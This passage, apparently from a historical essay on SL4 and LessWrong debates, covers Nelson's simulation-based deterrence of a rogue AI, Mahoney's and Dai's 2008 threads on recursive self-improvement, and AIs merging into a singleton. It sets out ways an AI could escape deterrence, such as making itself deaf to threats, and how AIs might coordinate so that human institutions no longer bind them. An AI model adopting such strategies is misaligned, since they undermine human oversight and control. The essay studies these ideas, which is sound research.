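For AIXI, each extra bit in a program's length halves its probability, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. The threat therefore works if the program for "I am in the simulation" is less than about ten bits longer than the program for "I am in the real world". The two programs are almost the same, since both describe one history up to the point where the AI appears. One then locates the first powerful AI in that history, and the other locates the second. Nelson's threat can work at such small odds because he asks the AI to give up so little. If he asked for half of its reward, the AI would have to think it at least 50% likely that it was in a simulation.

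Nelson made a second promise in case he had chosen the wrong threat. He would ask the Friendly AI which promise from 2007 would have worked best, and then act as though people had made that one. In November he restated this as an "Open Promise" with two limits. Keeping it should take no more than about 0.001% of people's resources after the Singularity, and it shouldn't require anything they considered blatantly unethical.

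### How deterrence could fail

Nelson called this a last line of defence. Nelson (2007), in *Things that could go wrong*, posted on 9 December, listed six ways an AI might turn out to be impossible to deter:

1. It destroys the world before it gets round to considering whether it is in a simulation.
2. It has to take shortcuts in its reasoning, and one of them makes it wrongly reject the idea.
3. Its programmers believe their own world is real and build in an axiom that the AI's world is too.
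4. It comes from an evolutionary process, in which acting as though the world is real proved so useful that it became an axiom.
5. It creates a large number of simulated copies of itself, which Nelson thought it might do if it used something like evidential decision theory (choosing whatever action would be the best news about the world).
6. Its goals refer explicitly to things outside any simulation, or forbid it to let anyone manipulate it with rewards and punishments.

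He considered the AI irrational in the first four cases, because AIs in that position would do better on average by taking the possibility seriously. He thought the plan had a small chance of working but might still be worth trying because so much was at stake.

Michael Vassar, who later became president of the Singularity Institute, added in the comments that the AI might think some other kind of simulation more likely than one that rewards kindness, or that people might be unable to commit to the plan. Nelson also passed on Gwern's emailed point that the AI could use more and more computing power to test whether its world ran on a limited machine.

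The last of these depends on how good the simulation has to be, which commenters on LessWrong later disagreed about. One expected a very intelligent AI to notice small discrepancies. Another replied that an AI that has never been outside a simulation doesn't know how much detail the real world has.

The AI must also want something that a simulation can supply. Nelson's example was unusually easy in this respect, because a calculation finished inside a simulation is still finished. But an AI that wants as many real paperclips as possible may not count simulated ones. It then loses nothing by assuming that its world is real, because if it is wrong, it could not have made any real paperclips anyway.

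### From threats to cooperation

According to a later LessWrong comment, Nelson's original version didn't quite make sense, but Norman Noman and others in the SL4 thread turned it into one that did. In their version, friendly and rogue AIs, presumably along with many others, cooperate by simulating each other. People have no first-mover advantage, and nobody deters anybody.

Under the bargain, a rogue AI that wins in one possible future might leave humanity a small share of the world. In exchange, a Friendly AI that wins in another would use a small share of its resources to run the calculation that the rogue AI wanted. Neither can contact the other, so each has to predict what the other would do. Another commenter pointed out that such a trade could work even if the rogue AI isn't confused about where it is, but only if it cares about what happens in a world it will never reach. The commenter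 who praised the new version was unsure whether the world really works that way. Bargains between AIs came up again on SL4 in 2008, when Dai suggested that AIs might merge.

A new objection to Nelson's original threat appeared on LessWrong in May 2010. A rogue AI could move first by modifying itself, before it looks at the outside world, so that it can't understand such threats. When the Friendly AI later simulated it, the copy would have made the same change, so threatening it would be pointless.

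One reply was that people could carry out the threat regardless. If they switch off deaf copies as well as hostile ones, an AI that foresees this may decide to keep listening. Another commenter put this into symbols. Let *P*b be the AI's chance of finishing its calculation if it takes the whole Earth, *P*g its chance if it spares people, and *P*n the probability that it is not in a simulation. A deaf AI succeeds only in the real world, so deafness pays if

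*P*b × *P*n > *P*g.

With chances of 99% and 95%, for example, the AI should make itself deaf only if it is more than about 96% sure that its world is real. But the objection was about an AI that acts before it has read anything. The reply works against such an AI only if it can guess, without any outside evidence, that its makers will punish it for not listening.

Nelson later took this kind of resistance more seriously. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (Nelson, 2012) includes an AI with a policy of ignoring coercion or retaliating against it. Nelson also noted that people never change what they do because of arguments that they live in a simulation, and that the reason for this may also apply to most other powerful minds. Much of the new list covered ways humanity might fail to keep its side of the deal. After a good outcome, people might not bother to run the simulations, might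 think it wrong to create minds for the purpose, or might keep a vague promise in the easiest way.

Turchin thought the plan's weak point was that the rogue AI may not believe that Nelson will have access to a Friendly AI in 2050, or that anyone will ever build one. He tried to remove the need for a Friendly AI by collecting about 40 arguments for sparing humanity and addressing them to any future AI. Vladimir Slepnev commented on an earlier draft in 2017 that Nelson's deterrence was its strongest idea and that Turchin's expansion of it didn't seem to work. Slepnev wrote that both sides have to verify such a deal, and that Turchin had no way to check that a future AI would keep its part. Nelson's version does better on this point because the Friendly AI sees what the copy does before rewarding it, but the rogue AI still has only a promise from 2007 to rely on.

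## Debates of 2008: self-improving AI and AIs that merge

In SL4's last busy weeks, subscribers argued about whether an AI could make itself more intelligent without help. Matt Mahoney started the argument on 15 June 2008 by asking whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement. A month later, Wei Dai asked how several powerful AIs would deal with each other and suggested that they might combine into one.

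### Mahoney's question

Mahoney wanted to see recursive self-improvement happen in a simulation, on however small a scale. The agents could be much less intelligent than people, but they had to work out how to improve without being given any outside information about how to do it. This ruled out genetic algorithms, in which programs change at random and survive only if they pass a test chosen by the programmer. He asked why anyone should believe that humans were about to do the real thing if nobody could build even a toy version.

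He listed four arguments that recursive self-improvement is possible:

- People improve themselves by studying and practising, though he doubted that this counts.
- Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, would give computers as much power as human brains within a few decades, or sooner with better algorithms.
- Making an intelligent machine more intelligent should be a simple matter of upgrading its hardware.
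- Human genes contain about 10⁷ bits of information, while a brain can learn about 10⁹. A person can therefore learn a hundred times as much as it took to specify the brain, so people should be capable of understanding their own design.

He also listed four arguments against:

- A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity.
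- An agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent.
- Nobody knows how to test for an IQ above 200.
- As far as he knew, there was no example of recursive self-improvement without evolution in humans, animals, machines or software.

There were a couple of candidates. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes applying a program that makes other programs run faster to its own code. This seems to meet Mahoney's conditions, since the program needs no outside information and can time its successor, but it might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second time and soon nothing.

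The other candidate is the Gödel machine, designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. It searches possible rewrites of its own code and adopts one when it can prove the rewrite is an improvement. Schmidhuber had published the idea by 2005, so a mathematical model already existed when Mahoney asked for one. But the search takes far too long to be practical.

### Whether a machine can build a more complex one

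The algorithmic complexity of something is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random bits have high complexity because the program has to contain nearly all of them.

On 22 June Peter de Blanc gave a counterexample to Mahoney's claim that a machine can't output one more complex than itself. His example was a machine that builds a copy of itself and adds one to a model number in the copy's memory. Each copy does the same, without end, so the machines are all different.

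Suppose the first machine has a complexity of 10 bits (a real one would have far more). Only 2,047 programs are 10 bits long or shorter, so at most 2,047 machines can have a complexity of 10 or less. At least one of the first 2,048 machines must be more complex than the first. The earliest such machine has a parent with a complexity of 10 or less, so that parent built a machine more complex than itself.

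Thomas McCabe replied two days later that this was correct but missed the point. He cited a theorem that limits the complexity of a program's output to the combined complexity of the program and its input, plus a small constant. De Blanc's example is compatible with the theorem, because describing the millionth machine requires only the first machine and the number 1,000,000, which takes about 20 bits to write. Complexity can rise in a chain of machines that receive nothing from outside, but only extremely slowly.

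None of this has much bearing on intelligence. De Blanc's millionth machine is no more capable than his first. McCabe pointed out that the complexity of a billion PCs is probably within a few orders of magnitude of a single PC's, though they can do far more. He added that any real device receives very complex input, so the limit would hardly matter.

The LessWrong post *Complexity and Intelligence* makes a similar argument at greater length. If the laws of physics fit into 500 bits, a program of about that length could print the whole universe. Printing only the Earth would take a much longer program, because it would also have to specify the Earth's location. Random noise has the highest complexity, so feeding an AI random bits would make it more complex but no cleverer. For the reason de Blanc gave, the post's claim that a closed system can never increase in complexity is slightly too strong,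 but its conclusion doesn't depend on that claim.

The post also rejects the idea that an agent able to build a more intelligent one must already be that intelligent, comparing it to the claim that Einstein's mother must have been "one heck of a physicist". Mahoney's argument contains some truth, since a program that can write a strong chess program can also play strong chess by writing that program and running it. But it might need a year to make its first move, while the program it wrote could answer in a second.

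In 2015, Yampolskiy still listed the claim about complexity among the possible obstacles to self-improvement. He cited Mahoney's original message but not the counterexample de Blanc posted in the same thread a week later.

### How a parent could test its child

Stuart Armstrong proposed a model, which he admitted was crude, in which agents start out artificially crippled and then improve. He also argued that people have rough ways of measuring intelligence above the human level, such as the tests subscribers had suggested of winning an election or making a blockbuster film. He conceded that a big gap remained between the model and these measures, because neither showed that an agent of human intelligence or above could improve itself.

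Mahoney answered on 20 June that the crippled agents would have to be able to tell whether their offspring still had the handicap, and that even then they could never surpass the original, uncrippled agent. He added that large crowds judge elections and films, and he considered a crowd more intelligent than any of its members. He asked who could judge something more intelligent than all of humanity.

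He then tried to build a model, using tests that are hard to pass but easy to mark. In one version, an agent makes a randomly altered copy of itself and the two play chess, having agreed that the loser dies. After many rounds, the survivor should play very well. One flaw is that the alteration might make the copy break the rules and kill its opponent after losing its queen. And if the agents ever solve chess, they can't improve further.

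Factoring larger and larger numbers would avoid the second flaw, since there is always a larger number. But Mahoney objected that no problem is provably hard, and that people consider a problem hard only because many have tried and failed to solve it. An agent that solves it has shown only that it is slightly more intelligent than those people.

This is wrong as a general claim, because mathematicians have proved that some problems are hard. But Mahoney needed problems whose answers are also easy to check, and a proof that one of those was hard would have shown that P and NP differ, which nobody had managed. He added that even such a proof would not be enough, because a hard type of problem has plenty of easy cases. Finding some numbers in a list that add up to zero is hard in general, but if the list is 1, 2, 3 and so on, it's obviously impossible. Choosing the hard cases takes intelligence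 too. This is a better argument than the one he made in October 2009, that nobody would know which NP-complete problems were hard.

In Mahoney's last version, the agents invent problems for each other and fight to the death over them. He thought the winner would on average be at least a little more intelligent than the loser. But most random changes make a program worse, and he doubted that the contest would detect intelligence well enough to offset this. He ended by asking for other ideas.

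### Mahoney's program and Denis's objection

On 14 September Mahoney announced that he had written a self-improving program, which he called "rather trivial", and a draft paper in which he tried to define recursive self-improvement rigorously. Yampolskiy summarises the definitions from a 2010 version of the paper.

A goal is a rule that gives each possible output a score. A program has that goal if more running time never lowers its score and can always eventually raise it. Roughly, one program improves on another if both have the same goal and the first gets a higher score in the same time. A program is recursively self-improving if, when given a special input, it outputs an improved version of itself, which can output a further improved version, and so on without end.

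This is easy to satisfy. Suppose the goal is to output as large a number as possible. The first program outputs its time limit, the second outputs twice its time limit, the third three times, and each can write the next. This is essentially de Blanc's machine with the model number used as the multiplier.

Mahoney also proved that the complexity of the *n*th program grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. Yampolskiy concluded from this that such programs could gain very little knowledge in practice. That is true of knowledge about the outside world, which a sealed program can't get by thinking. But a program could save an enormous amount of time by storing a table of the first billion prime numbers, and the table would add almost nothing to its complexity, since a short program can print it.

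Denis replied the next day that a program that rewrites itself is an illusion, because there is no real difference between a program and its data. His example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. A program that solves it keeps a list of moves still to be made. Someone might mistake this constantly changing list for a program that rewrites itself, but the program that produces the list stays the same. Denis thought the most a program could gain by overwriting its own code was a fixed amount of extra memory, which becomes negligible in a long calculation.

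Mahoney agreed that code and data could not be told apart. He wrote that, under his definitions, a self-improving program was no different from any program that does better with more time. This was a serious concession, because it meant the paper had not defined what he had asked about in June. Programs can still improve at their tasks, and it makes little practical difference whether the change is in their code or their data.

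He then tried to rescue the idea with examples. He suggested that self-improvement might include books on how to write books, computer-aided design of software or faster computers, and genetic engineering for larger brains, but would not include machine learning, education, evolution, culture or economic growth.

Mahoney gave two reasons for drawing the line there. Self-improvement must not use information that was unavailable at the start, and the agents doing the improving must know the goal and be able to measure their progress. Evolution fails the second test because it favours competitive fitness, while animals want to eat, have sex and stay alive. But some of his positive examples fail the first test, because engineers who design a faster chip learn from testing the previous one, and genetic engineers would have to find out what larger brains do.

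Denis wrote again in October and described self-improvement as finding ways to solve problems with less time and memory. A fully general method would start by looking for the shortest program that fits the problem, which no computer can do in every case. He proposed giving the program "context", meaning knowledge of which problems actually occur, since these are a tiny fraction of all mathematically possible problems. However, much of this knowledge would have to come from outside the program, which Mahoney's definition does not allow.

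Others later built models of the kind Mahoney had asked for. Wang (2018) formally described programs that get better at producing good successors. In simulations, the time needed to find the best program grew only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But this search ends once it finds that program, much as Mahoney's chess players have nothing left to learn once they solve the game.

On SL4 itself, *simplistic models of capability growth* (Hines, February 2009) set out six simple mathematical models so that people could say which one they had in mind. In the simplest, an engineer improves a system at a steady rate. In another, the system improves itself at a rate proportional to its capability, which gives exponential growth. If the rate is inversely proportional to capability, growth slows, and each doubling takes four times as long as the last.

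Hines thought that most talk about AGI assumed steady engineering up to some threshold and exponential growth after it. The last of the six models shows how this could fail. Every step of the system's work passes through a part that it can improve, with speed *m*, and a part that it can't, with speed *n*. Its overall speed is

1 / (1/*n* + 1/*m*).

If both speeds are 10, the overall speed is 5. Raising *m* to 90 brings it to 9, but no improvement to *m* can bring it to 10.

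In November Willison (2026) quoted a statement in which Anthropic, the company that develops the AI Claude, said it was approaching recursive self-improvement and expected Claude to find ways of getting more out of its computing power entirely by itself. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had noted in July that some people already use the term "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI's abilities to its improvement. Feedback alone doesn't meet Mahoney's definition, which rules out information from outside, and he excluded machine learning by name.

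### Why AIs might merge

Dai's message of 16 July began with the example of two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because one side knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have more trouble getting managers and staff to act in the owners' interests.

Dai thought that merging would be more attractive to AIs because they could avoid this trouble. Two AIs could build a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then hand over all their information and property to it. They would need to check the new AI only once, while building it. Dai expected this to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, as a trading partner might have to.

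After each merger, the remaining AIs would have the same reason to merge again. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily turn into a singleton, a single agent in control of everything. Minds that can't merge but can modify themselves could instead all adopt the same combined utility function, with a trusted third party to verify the change. That process might stop at two groups, because nobody would be left to act as the third party.

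The AIs can choose weights for the average without solving the problem Dai had raised with Freeman the previous November, which was how to compare one person's utility with another's. They only need weights that leave each of them better off than it would be alone. A bigger problem is that Dai's check covers only the new AI. One of the original AIs could secretly keep some of its property, or a copy of itself, and compete with the new AI while still getting its share of the merger.

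According to the LessWrong post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Robin Hanson had argued for helping present-day institutions such as laws survive into the age of AI, so that humans could live comfortably on their "retirement income". The post argued that this effort would probably be futile, because AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves.

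### Paperclips and staples

Dai found a problem with his own proposal. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), posted on 7 September, nearly eight weeks after the first message, describes two AIs that would refuse to merge in this way even though both could gain from cooperating. It was one of his last contributions to the list, since the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* shows him starting no SL4 threads after 2008.

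One of the AIs wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half of the universe each.

Dai gave no probabilities, so suppose that a merged AI would have a 51% chance of success if it went for paperclips and a 49% chance if it went for staples. It maximises the sum of the two utility functions, so its expected utilities are

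paperclips: 0.51  
staples: 0.49  
choosing at random: 0.5 × 0.51 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.50

and it always makes paperclips. The staple AI can work this out beforehand. If it has any chance at all on its own, it will refuse to merge.

Changing the weights doesn't help. With a weight of 0.49 on paperclips and 0.51 on staples, the two options come out equal, but the merged AI has no reason to choose fairly between them. Any change in the odds would make it always choose the same one. In standard decision theory, the expected utility of a random choice is an average of the options' utilities, so it can never be higher than that of the best option. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into one that was irrational by this standard.

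A LessWrong commenter later proposed a way round this, in which the AIs give up their power, toss a coin they both trust, and then build an AI that pursues only the winner's goal. Suppose a war would leave each with a 20% chance of success. The coin toss gives the paperclip AI 0.5 × 0.51 = 25.5% and the staple AI 24.5%, so both should accept. The AI they build is an ordinary maximiser and perfectly rational.

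This works for the paperclips and staples, provided that the loser can't back out after the toss. Something has to hold the property in the meantime and be certain to follow the result. The two AIs may not need a coin if they merge before anyone knows which goal will be easier, because the merged AI's later estimate can serve the same purpose. But Dai's theoretical point still holds, since the AIs as a group prefer a coin toss to either certain choice, which no AI maximising a weighted sum of their utilities would do.

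The coin works less well in Dai's second example, in which the AIs disagree about facts, although the commenter thought that it solved the problem in general. The AIs find a locked safe, and each try at the combination costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 and a dollar at 2, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each would try its own guess, because the expected value is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, more than the value of the dollar. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess only a 45% chance, worth 1.35, and would keep the money. Both AIs would therefore rather stay separate.

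If they toss a coin to decide whose beliefs the merged AI gets, it will try only one guess. Each original AI then expects the safe to open at most half the time. Even if they share the dollar they save, each expects no more than 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5, which is less than 2.7. They could agree in advance that the merged AI must try both guesses, but it would then act against its own beliefs, which is the kind of irrationality Dai had in mind.

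The AIs would also have to agree on the coin's odds. Suppose that in a war the paperclip AI would have a 30% chance of success and the staple AI 10%. Any coin that favours paperclips between about 59% and 80% of the time would leave both better off than fighting, but they would prefer different odds within that range. Another LessWrong commenter, who traced the idea of merging to Dai and Freeman on SL4, considered this kind of bargaining much harder than enforcing the result, and thought the hardest part was distinguishing it from extortion.
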